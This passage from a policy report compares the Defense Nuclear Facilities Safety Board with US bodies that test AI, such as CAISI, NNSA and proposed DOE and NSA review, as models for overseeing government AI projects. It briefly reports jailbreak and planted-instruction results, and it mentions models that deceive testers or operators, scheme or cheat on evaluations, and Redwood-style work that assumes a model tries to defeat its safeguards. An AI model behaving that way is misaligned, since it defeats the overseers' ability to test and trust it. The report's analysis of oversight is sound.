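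Although the regulator is a separate agency, the president can still influence its rules. In a September 2026 letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers questioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's "wholesale revision" of its rules under an executive order. The revision covers 47 regulations, and the lawmakers asked whether the commission had assessed the combined effect on safety.

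The 1974 split did not bring outside review to the weapons sites. The new regulator had no general authority over the reactors that made plutonium for bombs or the plants that shaped it. DOE inherited these sites and reviewed them itself, much as the AEC had done.

### Why Congress created the safety board

During the Cold War, the US government shielded weapons production from outside oversight to make as many weapons as it could, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Erosion of Independent Health and Safety Oversight* (2026). This harmed workers, neighbours and the land around the plants. AllGov's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* recounts that by the 1980s, journalists were reporting contaminated air, soil and water at sites from Washington state to South Carolina. The Chernobyl disaster in 1986 drew attention to a plutonium reactor at the Hanford site in Washington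 that, like Chernobyl's, used graphite and lacked the heavy containment building of an ordinary American power plant.

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board in September 1988 through that year's defence authorisation act. The board gives the Energy Secretary independent analysis, advice and recommendations on protecting workers and the public. *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (Sosson, 2026), a DOE presentation, quotes the law's description of the Secretary as "operator and regulator" of the weapons sites. Congress had moved the regulation of civilian reactors to a separate agency in 1974, but it kept the Secretary as regulator of the weapons sites and added the board as an adviser.

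The board covers DOE's nuclear weapons plants and many of its radioactive waste facilities. It does not cover naval reactors, the transport of nuclear explosives or civilian research. It also has no authority over the safety of the weapons themselves, meaning whether a finished warhead could go off by accident. It can examine warhead assembly and disassembly, because an accident there could kill workers and spread plutonium.

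#### Members, staff and clearances

The president appoints the five members with the Senate's consent, under the rules on expertise and party balance that Hastings-Woodhouse would copy for AI. Members must come from civilian life, and the U.S. Code bars them from working for DOE or having a significant financial relationship with it. These rules make it hard for DOE to fill the board with its own people.

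A staff of engineers and other specialists does most of the board's work. In 2014, Congress cut the limit on the staff's size from 150 full-time employees to 130. Sosson says the board has resident inspectors who watch hazardous work at five sites, and that it investigates complaints from workers and the public. DOE typically gives the board more than 3,000 documents a year.

Much of this information is secret, so members and staff need security clearances. The law lets the Secretary refuse access to anyone who lacks the right clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The board holds that these are the only grounds for refusal. If it is right, DOE may refuse to show a file to a particular inspector on those grounds but may not withhold it from the board as a whole.

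#### How a recommendation works

A formal recommendation is the board's main tool. It starts a fixed procedure:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft at least 30 days before the final version, so that DOE can comment.
2. The board publishes the final version. The Secretary then has 45 days to respond and may accept or reject all or part of it, as DNFSB's *About Board Recommendations* explains.
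3. If the Secretary rejects any of it, the board can stand by the recommendation or revise it. The Secretary then makes a final decision, which the U.S. Code (2023) requires him to publish with his reasons and send to six committees of Congress.
4. For anything he accepts, the Secretary must give the board a plan within 90 days.

If the board believes that a threat is imminent or severe, its recommendation also goes to the president, who decides instead of the Secretary. The board's recommendations are never binding, but if the Secretary decides not to follow one, the board can force him to say so publicly and explain why.

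Congress probably withheld the power to give orders because it did not want an outside body to be able to halt weapons production. There was also a reasonable argument that if the board could direct operations at plants the Secretary runs, each might blame the other after an accident. The drawback is that the board depends on the Secretary caring what Congress and the public think.

### What happened to the board's advice

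In 1995, the board told DOE in Recommendation 95-2 that DOE's safety rules were too scattered and that managers should build safety into the planning of every job. DOE accepted this without the board having to order it, and created a system called Integrated Safety Management, which it wrote into its contracts with the companies that run its sites. Before starting a task, a contractor had to define the work, identify its hazards and put controls in place. It then had to keep the work within those controls and learn from the results. It is hard to know how many accidents the system prevented, but it changed how people across the weapons sites planned their work.

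In 2019, the board warned in Recommendation 2019-2 that an accident at the tritium plants at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. Tritium is a radioactive form of hydrogen used in warheads. DOE rejected the recommendation. In 2023, the board instead required DOE to report every year on improvements to the plants' safety systems, which the board could do without the Secretary's agreement. DOE missed the deadline for the report due in April 2026.

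Acceptance doesn't guarantee results either. In 2021, DOE accepted Recommendation 2020-1, which concerned its nuclear safety rules and ageing buildings. Five years later, the board was still waiting for some of the work DOE had promised in its plan.

### The fight over access

In May 2018, DOE issued Order 140.1, which changed how its staff dealt with the board. DOE claimed the right to decide what fell within the board's jurisdiction and to withhold drafts and internal discussions. The board held a public hearing that August. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the board's staff said they had had trouble getting information since the order, including documents about a worker's complaint and safety problems at Los Alamos's plutonium facility. DOE officials denied that they were changing their approach to safety.

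Congress sided with the board. Its defence act for fiscal 2020 replaced the board's right to "ready access" with "prompt and unfettered access", regardless of the hazard category DOE had assigned to a building. The act also confirmed that the board could see internal deliberations, provided it did not publish them. The GAO later found that DOE had been wrong to claim that it, and not the board, should decide what access was appropriate. DOE revised the order, and in 2022 it and the board signed an agreement on how they would work together.

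The same dispute arose again in 2026. On March 10, two senior DOE officials, James McConnell of the NNSA and Greg Sosson, told the managers of DOE's sites in a memorandum not to give the board drafts of new safety standards. Managers who thought a request might exceed the board's authority were to withhold the information and refer the request to headquarters and DOE's lawyers.

DNFSB (2026) published the memorandum with its reply in April. McConnell and Sosson argued that the board was an advisory body, that many buildings on a weapons site are neither nuclear nor related to defence, and that DOE had to protect the confidential deliberations of the president and the Secretary. Patricia Lee, the board's only member, replied that the law requires the Secretary to provide whatever access "the Board considers necessary", and that Congress had already settled the argument about drafts.

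DOE is right that the board's authority has limits, and some requests might well exceed them. But if DOE decides where the limits are, it can avoid an unwelcome review by declaring the subject outside the board's authority. Lee has the better argument on drafts, since the 2020 law would not need to forbid the board from publishing deliberative information if the board could never see any.

The dispute soon affected safety reviews. At the Pantex Plant in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle warheads, technicians use electrical testers on nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into a device. The board's staff wanted to check the testers and met with the NNSA about them twice early in the year. On March 11, the day after the memorandum, the NNSA said it was pausing its help while it considered whether the subject was within the board's jurisdiction, and the staff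 could not finish the review.

In July, DNFSB (2026) told Congress that DOE had explicitly refused eight requests in six months and that these access problems were "the most significant in its history". Some refusals ended access that DNFSB staff had had for years. They could no longer listen to a regular call on which NNSA sites discussed safety problems, or read weekly highlights from the Y-12 plant in Tennessee. Officials at the Nevada National Security Site, which carries out experiments with plutonium, blacked out parts of reports. The Nevada dispute was still unresolved when *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (Neugeboren, 2026) reported on it in late November.

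The board cannot enforce its right of access itself. It must tell Congress every six months what access DOE has refused. Congress can then change the law, as it did after 2018, or threaten DOE's budget, but the hazardous work continues in the meantime.

### A board with one member

The board needs a quorum of three members to make formal decisions. It fell below three in October 2023 and again in early 2025, when its former chair, Joyce Connery, retired. That left Lee and the acting chairman, Thomas Summers. Lee has been the only member since Summers finished his second term that October. Lee's term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

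Recent Democratic and Republican administrations both failed to fill the board's seats, according to nuclear-news' *DOE Again Denies Access to Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026), a campaigners' appeal. Congress accidentally made the shortage worse. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) notes that the 2020 law that strengthened the board's access also stopped most members from staying on after their terms expired. The president must nominate a successor within 180 days or explain the delay to a Senate committee, so the president can meet the requirement while a seat stays empty.

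After a year without a quorum, the board could no longer issue formal recommendations. The Spokesman-Review reported that it could then offer only nonbinding advice. DOE never had to follow a formal recommendation, but the change matters because the Secretary must answer one publicly by a deadline, whereas he can ignore an informal letter.

Some of the board's work continues. Exchange Monitor reported that before Summers left, he gave senior staff limited authority, including the power to require reports from DOE. The resident inspectors remain at the sites. But Lee told Energy Secretary Chris Wright that some of his officials had cited the missing quorum as a reason for not answering the board's requests. She argued that DOE's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has. She seems right about the law, but an administration could weaken the board by leaving its seats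 empty and then use that weakness as a reason to ignore it.

The board has also caused some of its own problems. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) cites earlier assessments that found the board was becoming less effective, largely because its members did not get along. The board has since fixed most of the problems those assessments identified.

DOE has also changed a less formal check, Hanford's citizens' advisory board. The board used to have as many as 70 members, and local groups nominated their own representatives. Cary reports in *'Highly disrespectful.' White House to pick who will advise feds on Hanford* that the White House will now choose 20 people from 25 applicants. DOE says this will give people who live near the site more influence.

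### The case for keeping review inside DOE

There are reasonable arguments for leaving safety to the agency that does the work. Plutonium plants are unusual and have long histories, so the people who run them know things about the pipes and wiring that outsiders can't learn quickly. DOE already has inspectors, internal assessors and specialists in every relevant field, and it can ask why taxpayers should pay a second group of engineers to read the same documents.

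Outside review also takes time. Staff must find thousands of documents and prepare briefings, and a late objection can force a contractor to redesign a building. DOE is under pressure to clean up old waste faster and to make more plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. McConnell and Sosson added that DOE's duties are broader than the board's. The department must protect workers and the public, but also keep secrets and maintain the country's weapons. A board that looks only at safety may recommend a small safety improvement that seriously hinders the department's other work.

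The law deals with part of this objection by requiring the board to consider whether its recommendations are technically and economically feasible. The board itself is also cheap, receiving about $42 million from Congress in 2024, compared with roughly $24 billion for the NNSA. Fixing the faults it finds is expensive, but finding them after construction or an accident would usually cost more. The board told Congress that early access lets its staff spot problems before they affect cost or schedule. DOE's refusal to share drafts therefore undermines its own complaint about delay, because the board can object to a safety rule only after DOE has finished it, when changes are most disruptive.

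The argument about duplicated expertise is weaker than it looks. The board says DOE "often struggles to maintain sufficient expertise" in preventing accidental nuclear chain reactions. Even when inside and outside experts are equally good, they report to different people. In 2025, after workers complained about how a contractor checked the quality of safety components at Pantex, the board investigated and identified 19 ways to improve safety. DOE's own specialists might have found the same improvements, but the workers evidently thought it was worth telling someone else.

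The main problem with DOE's case is its history. DOE and its predecessors employed excellent scientists throughout the decades when the weapons sites were poisoning their surroundings. These agencies lacked a reason to slow down more than they lacked knowledge, and outside review can supply that reason.

DOE seems to be loosening some of its internal checks, which weakens its case. In August 2026, it announced Project Velocity, which revised 46 directives for its laboratories and plants and cancelled four others. DOE describes this as a change from following procedures to judging contractors by results. In a November letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), lawmakers asked DOE's inspector general to investigate. They want to know whether contractors drafted any of the new rules, and they fear that the changes eliminate standard reporting of accidents and injuries. Without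 reliable reports of what went wrong, it's hard to judge contractors by their results.

### How much of this would work for AI?

Several of the board's features would suit a government AI project well. Congress could bar members of a similar board from having financial ties to the sponsor or its contractors, require the sponsor to respond publicly to the board's formal advice, and let the board decide what information it needs. The experience of 2018 and 2026 suggests that the law should spell out the board's right to information in great detail.

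Resident inspectors may be the best idea to copy. Most of what DOE withdrew in 2026 was routine calls, schedules and weekly reports, from which an inspector can learn what is about to happen and what people are worried about. An AI reviewer who received only a polished safety case before each decision would miss this information. A resident reviewer could sit in on the technical team's meetings, read the records of failed tests and notice that the engineers had stopped mentioning a problem.

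Other features fit AI poorly. The board's authority is limited to buildings that meet the legal definition of a defence nuclear facility, and people have argued for years about which ones do. An AI model might start in a company's data centre, move to a DOE laboratory for further training and end up on a Pentagon network. A law for AI would have to give reviewers authority over the model, its copies and its later versions wherever they went.

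Congress would also have to drop the exclusion for weapons. It can make sense for one body to inspect the weapons factory and another to assess the weapons, because assembling a warhead poses different dangers from storing a finished one. With AI, the model is usually the main source of danger, so a board that could inspect the data centre but not the model would be mostly useless.

The nuclear timetable is too slow as well. The draft period, the Secretary's reply and the implementation plan can take 165 days in total before DOE fixes anything. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their release. The sponsor of an AI project might have replaced the model several times before it produced its plan. An AI board would need either much shorter deadlines or the power to pause work while the sponsor considered its advice.

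The biggest difference between nuclear and AI projects is how well people understand the hazards. Nuclear engineers can measure radiation and estimate how a building will behave in an earthquake. Their estimates are sometimes wrong, as Castle Bravo showed, but they have equations and decades of accident records to work from, while nobody has an equation that predicts whether an AI model will deceive its operators.

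In LA-602, Konopinski and his colleagues could replace each unknown number with a pessimistic guess because they knew which quantities mattered. AI researchers often don't know which quantities matter, but they can still assume the worst. Redwood Research, one of the groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack, studies safeguards on the assumption that a model is actively trying to defeat them. This is sensible, but it depends on people thinking of the ways a very capable model might try.

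On balance, this difference seems to strengthen the case for outside review. A sponsor that cannot calculate the danger has to rely on judgement, which ambition and fear of a rival can easily distort. A biased official can honestly read an ambiguous AI test as reassuring, whereas bias is much less likely to affect a calculation of how much plutonium starts a chain reaction. The argument against review is that if nobody understands the risk well, outsiders may add little except delay, while the developers at least know their own model.

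Strict rules on financial ties would also shrink the pool of candidates more for an AI board than for a nuclear one, which can recruit from universities, the navy and electricity companies. The rules would exclude many employees of the AI developers, at least until they had left and sold their shares.

Outside review of the weapons sites began 46 years after the Manhattan Project started, when the Cold War was nearly over and the damage was obvious. It has since weakened while DOE tries to increase production. An AI project would most need a strong reviewer during a race with China, but Congress would probably find it hardest to impose one then.

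### The six questions

These answers apply to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board unless they name another body.

1. **Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?** The president appoints members with the Senate's consent. Recent court rulings on independent boards affect whether he can dismiss them, but he can also weaken the board by leaving seats empty.
2. **Who pays them?** Congress gives the board its own budget, so DOE cannot cut off its money.
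3. **What may they see?** By law, almost anything the board considers necessary, if the person asking has the right clearance and needs the information. In 2026, DOE refused or ignored many requests.
4. **Do they have the expertise?** Yes, in nuclear safety. The law requires expert members and the board has a technical staff, though Congress limits its size and only one member remains. The board was not set up to assess AI models.
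5. **Can they stop work?** No. The board can only advise the Secretary, or the president if a threat is imminent or severe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a civilian reactor.
6. **Who learns their findings?** The Secretary, Congress and, apart from secret material, the public. The board published the memorandum that restricted its access, along with its objections.

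## Testing bodies inside the US executive branch

The executive branch employs people who can test AI models, which Congress did not design the nuclear safety board to do. They work mainly at the Commerce Department and DOE, and have already examined dozens of commercial models. They are less suited to checking the government's own AI, because their agreements mostly assume that a private company built the model and because they work for the president, who sponsors the Genesis Mission and the Pentagon's contracts.

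### CAISI

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards. The Biden administration founded it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name and changed the mission to helping American companies compete and watching for threats from foreign models. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", as quoted in Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

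CAISI's name changed again in autumn 2026, after Trump ordered agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though NIST's website still uses both names.

CAISI cannot require companies to submit models, so it relies on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 it signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can find capabilities the safeguards would otherwise hide.

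The centre has very little money for this work. By the end of September, none of the six teams described in NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* was hiring. The Associated Press reported in November that the director who took over after the April firing had resigned within a few months, and that the head of NIST was filling in. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

CAISI's published work suggests that its staff are good at testing. In September 2025, it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents based on the same DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their task.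 A laboratory would want results like these before letting an agent operate its equipment.

CAISI has since published assessments of two more Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It now publishes much less about American models. In 2024, when it was still the AI Safety Institute, it and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but most of the 40-odd evaluations it had completed by May 2026 are not public. If CAISI discloses this little about American companies' models, it would probably disclose even less about a model that belonged to the US government.

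In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its safety reports. In the autumn, NIST did announce a CAISI document on how developers should prepare for incidents during training and testing. The guidance is useful, but it doesn't include results for particular models.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. Both could happen, but for the review of government projects the arrangement looks like a step backwards, because the White House leads the Genesis Mission and would hear CAISI's doubts about it before anyone else.

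### Could CAISI test a government model?

CAISI's mandate does not forbid it from testing government models, but it does not require any agency to cooperate either. The mission set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* mainly covers "commercial" systems and agreements with private developers. One item is to evaluate the capabilities of "U.S. and adversary" systems, which could include a model that DOE trained. Another is to conduct evaluations with the Pentagon, DOE and the intelligence agencies. The Energy Secretary could therefore invite CAISI to test a DOE laboratory's model, but could also decline to do so, or end the test if early results looked bad.

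CAISI has some influence over what the government buys. It has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles purchasing for much of the government, to help evaluate models for USAi, a platform on which agencies try out commercial AI. Testing at this stage is useful because an agency can still choose another product. However, the agreement concerns company-built models, and it does not cover what the Pentagon puts on its classified networks.

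The centre also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts who share methods and sometimes join its evaluations. When the Biden administration created the taskforce in 2024, its members included the Pentagon, DOE and ten national laboratories. CAISI's testers therefore already know many of the people whose projects they might review. These contacts would help them understand a government model but could also make criticising it awkward, especially as CAISI needs the laboratories' help with chemical and nuclear questions.

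Secret models are harder for CAISI to test. Its mission is to lead unclassified evaluations, although its May agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Its experience with models that lack safeguards would help, because the Pentagon wants models that refuse fewer requests. But a test of the model alone would not show how it behaves after it has been trained further and given military data and access to military software. To examine the model in that form, CAISI's testers would have to hold security clearances, have a need to know and get the Pentagon's permission.

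CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops ways to analyse data without seeing it directly. If these methods eventually worked for frontier models, reviewers could test a secret model without holding a copy of it, though someone would still have to tell them that the model existed.

Under its mission, CAISI is supposed to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These examples don't include loss of control or misuse by the government, although CAISI's staff do study problems related to loss of control, including agents that cheat on evaluations. CAISI might therefore find a government model safe enough without anyone having considered how the government could misuse it.

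CAISI would still be a better tester of DOE's models than DOE itself, because Lutnick does not run the Genesis Mission and will not be blamed if it falls behind. But he and Energy Secretary Chris Wright both answer to Trump, and Commerce has some interests of its own. Its chip research office has signed an agreement to award $500 million to SandboxAQ, which builds AI models for science, so a Commerce tester who examined SandboxAQ's models would be reviewing one of the department's own investments.

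Congress could make CAISI more secure by authorising its funding and writing it into law, so that a secretary could not remake it with a press release. In June 2026, the House Science Committee advanced California Republican Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to do this, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). But Congress would also have to require agencies to submit their models if it wanted to create a reviewer of government AI.

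### NNSA's classified tests

DOE's nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA, tests whether commercial models would help someone build a nuclear weapon. CAISI could not easily do this, because testers have to know the correct answers to judge a model's answers, and the correct answers are usually secret.

In 2024, Anthropic let NNSA experts test its Claude 3 Sonnet model in a top secret environment, where they tried to draw out information useful to a bomb-maker. Anthropic and NNSA then used what they had learned to build a safeguard, which Anthropic described in August 2025. NNSA wrote a list of signs that a conversation about nuclear technology was dangerous, at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's engineers. Anthropic used the list to build an automatic filter and tested it on several hundred invented prompts, because it did not want to hand over customers' conversations.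 The filter distinguished dangerous prompts from harmless ones, such as questions about reactors or nuclear medicine, with about 96% accuracy.

The government's partnership with Anthropic shows that secret review is technically possible. The government kept its weapons secrets and Anthropic kept its users' data private, yet the engineers still learned enough to improve the product. It is unclear whether the partnership continued after Trump's February 2026 order that agencies stop using Anthropic's technology.

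The same method would not work as well for NNSA's own AI. A commercial model fails the test if it can explain how to design a warhead, but a model that NNSA trains to design weapons components is meant to have that kind of capability. Its reviewers would have to check who can use the model, how well the agency guards the weights, and whether the model's AI agents stay within their instructions. Most people with the clearances to do this would work for NNSA, so the agency would largely be reviewing itself.

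### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed making DOE the main federal examiner of frontier AI. Blumenthal wanted a federal body "on the lookout" for threats to infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties, according to Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up an evaluation programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

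The bill covers any AI system trained with more than 10^26 calculations, about five times the usual estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The Secretary could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to pass it into law. This makes it hard for a sponsor to exempt its own project by changing the definition. It also makes the threshold slow to change, even though a specialised biology model might be dangerous well below it.

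Developers would have to take part and, when the Secretary asked, hand over whatever the programme needed, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered system without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. DOE would run classified tests for loss of control, scheming and use by foreign enemies or terrorists, using red teams as skilled as real attackers. Where feasible, it would also arrange independent outside assessments.

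The bill's ban on deployment is enforceable only once a system leaves the company, and Kwon and Casper read the whole bill that way. But the duty to take part applies to anyone who has taken steps to start training a covered system, so a company that refused to hand over a half-trained model might already owe the fine.

A more serious gap in the ban is that models do not have to pass the tests. Developers comply by joining the programme and providing the materials. If DOE found that a model had tried to deceive its testers, it would write a formal report with recommended safeguards, and the company could then legally release the model. DOE has no power under the bill to refuse a release, and its only awkward substitute is to delay one by asking for more information.

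#### Would the government count as a developer?

The bill probably does not cover federal agencies, at least when they build the model themselves. It defines a developer as a "person" that designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce", but it does not define "person". In *Return Mail v. United States Postal Service* (2019), the Supreme Court applied a long-standing presumption that the word does not include the federal government. The reference to commerce also suggests that agencies are excluded, since an agency that trained a model for intelligence analysis would not be selling it to anyone. Fining an agency would also achieve little, because the money would come from the Treasury and go back to it.

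The bill would cover some government work through the companies involved. OpenAI clearly counts as a person under the bill, and selling a model to the Pentagon probably counts as commerce, so DOE could ask to see the military version as well as the public one.

It is unclear whether the bill would cover the national laboratories. Private contractors run 16 of the 17, and a contractor such as Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, is a legal person. The bill might well apply if Battelle's staff trained a large model and offered it to companies in other states, but if they trained it for DOE's own use, Battelle could argue that no commerce was involved. A centralised project would raise the same question on a much larger scale, and its lawyers would have a strong reason to choose a structure that avoided review.

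Congress could fix this by adding one sentence to the bill to include federal agencies and their contractors. It might need another sentence on misuse of a model by the US government. The bill's list of adverse incidents includes weaponisation by adversaries of the United States and a "significant erosion of civil liberties", but it does not clearly include such misuse.

### Should DOE be the examiner?

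There are good practical reasons for DOE to test frontier models. The computers, cleared staff and secure sites that help it run the Genesis Mission would also help it examine a company's model, and CAISI's budget would be a tiny share of DOE's. NNSA has already shown how to use weapons specialists to test a commercial model. A new agency would need years to assemble the same resources and expertise.

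The objection is that DOE also builds AI. Wright is responsible for DOE's work on the Genesis Mission and would also run the evaluation programme. If the bill covered a laboratory's contractor, DOE would be examining work it had paid for. If an evaluator thought a model was too dangerous for Genesis scientists to use, she would be asking Wright to delay a programme he has staked his reputation on. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and regulating it.

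DOE would have trouble being neutral about private models too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have pledged a total of $500 million in tools and computing to the Genesis Mission. A department that depends on these gifts may be reluctant or slow to fine the donors. It could also be too strict with a company that isn't a partner.

The bill would also require DOE's programme to develop options for preventing or managing artificial superintelligence if it seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures". The bill doesn't nationalise anything or give DOE the power to do so, but it asks the people who judge how dangerous private AI is to draw up plans for the government to take it over. DOE, which inherited the work of the Manhattan Project, would be an obvious candidate to run a nationalised project. Its officials would then have an incentive to exaggerate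 the danger of a private model before a takeover and to play it down afterwards.

Someone who favours DOE could reply that every expert agency has interests, and that an examiner without DOE's knowledge would believe whatever the developers told it. That is a reasonable argument for keeping DOE as the examiner of private models, but Congress could give the government's own models to a different body, which could borrow DOE's specialists and computers but would not answer to Wright. The bill's provision for independent outside assessments is a small start, although DOE would currently decide when they were feasible.

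### The bill's prospects and its rivals

The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Commerce Committee on the day the senators introduced it, and it does not seem to have moved since. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, as will Obernolte's bill if it hasn't passed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is reworking another proposal, the FRONTIER Act, to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors.

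A newer bill, the American AI Security Act, would give the job to the National Security Agency (NSA). Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on November 10, 2026. Developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first deploying them and after any substantial change, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* explains. The NSA would have 30 days for its review and could extend it by 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

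This is much stronger than S. 2938 because the findings have consequences. Its main weakness is that developers could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so an agency that was understaffed or reluctant to find problems could let a model through by not finishing the review in time. Gottheimer argues that private testing organisations lack the capacity and clearances to replace government reviews. He is probably right about the most secret tests. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, so it would not be independent of the buyer if it reviewed a model meant for the Pentagon's classified networks.

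### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The White House has so far preferred voluntary promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of SpaceX, Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment (whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended) during training and deployment. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) reports that they will also commission independent outside assessments and set up board committees to receive the audit reports and make sure the problems get fixed.

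The accord is "morally binding", meaning nobody can enforce it in court. Trump signed it, but the reported commitments apply to companies, not to DOE or the Pentagon. A company could ask its outside assessors to examine a version it had built for the military, but the assessors would need the government's permission to see how the military used it.

Even so, the arrangement would be a decent pattern for an agency. It separates the staff who monitor a model from the outsiders who assess it, and sends the results to people above the project's managers. An agency has no board of directors to receive the reports, so Congress would have to decide who should.

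Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that will coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other three members are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) adds that the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

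The Force is not a testing body. Its charter directs it to review how the government learns of hacks and other AI incidents and to recommend ways to respond better with existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It must also report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the role the government should play. The report is due around February 1, 2027, counting from the announcement. The White House could extend the work or transfer it elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*.

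The Force could improve the review of government projects by recommending, for example, that agencies report their own AI incidents or that CAISI test the models they build. Its members know how the government uses AI, and they are senior enough for agencies to listen. But they are poorly placed to recommend an outside reviewer with real powers, because such a reviewer would restrict both Michael and Clayton. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic and oversees the office that buys the Pentagon's AI, and Clayton heads an intelligence community that uses AI in secret.

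Clayton thinks that falling behind in AI would increase the risks, particularly those from adversaries, and that a country in the lead can deal with them better, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). This view has some merit, because a country that leads in AI has more time to study a dangerous model and more influence over everyone else's. But any pause for safety, and any reviewer who asks for one, can look like a threat to that lead.

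Trump has also commissioned a report on AI's risks from his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, the Associated Press reported in November. The 2025 order that set up the council makes the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, one of its chairs. Kratsios also leads the Genesis Mission.

### The six questions

1. **Who appoints the reviewers, and who can remove them?** At CAISI, the Commerce Secretary and the head of NIST control the leadership, and the government fired one director within days. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary would choose the evaluators, and the bill would not protect them from dismissal.
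2. **Who pays them?** Congress funds CAISI through the Commerce Department, at $10 million a year. S. 2938 contains no money for the DOE programme, so it might have to compete with the Genesis Mission for funds.
3. **What may they see?** CAISI sees what developers agree to show it, often including models without safeguards, and it would need an invitation to examine an agency's model. DOE could demand code, data and weights from private developers, but probably not from another agency.
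4. **Do they have the expertise?** CAISI has skilled testers but too few of them. DOE has far more scientists and computers, and its weapons experts can judge secrets that CAISI's staff mostly cannot see. Neither has much experience of testing for misuse by the government.
5. **Can they stop work?** CAISI cannot. DOE could block the deployment of a model whose developer refused to cooperate, but not one that simply did badly in its tests.
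6. **Who learns their findings?** CAISI tells the developer and other parts of the government, and publishes a small share of its results. DOE would send each developer a report and give Congress a summary of the programme's results every year. The bill does not require it to tell the public anything.

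## Inspectors general, auditors, Congress and the courts

The testers at Commerce and DOE work for officials who answer to the president. Other US bodies are at least partly outside that chain of command. Inspectors general work inside agencies but also report to Congress, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) works only for Congress, and federal judges hold their posts for life. Several of these bodies can see secret work, but none of them was designed to judge whether an AI model is dangerous.

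### Inspectors general

Congress created most inspectors general under a 1978 law to find waste, fraud and mismanagement. They have a right to their agency's records, and the agency's head normally may not stop them from starting or finishing an inquiry.

The Pentagon is an exception. The U.S. Code lets the Defense Secretary forbid an inquiry that needs information about intelligence, sensitive operational plans or other matters whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security, if he decides that national security requires the ban. The inspector general then has 30 days to tell Congress, and the Secretary has another 30 days to give his reasons. Congress might therefore wait two months for an explanation, although Hegseth wants new models in use within a month.

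Many of the Pentagon's riskiest uses of AI, such as ranking targets or sifting intercepted messages, would probably fall into these categories. The 1978 law does not give the Energy Secretary a similar power, so DOE's inspector general is in a stronger legal position than the Pentagon's, even on AI for nuclear weapons.

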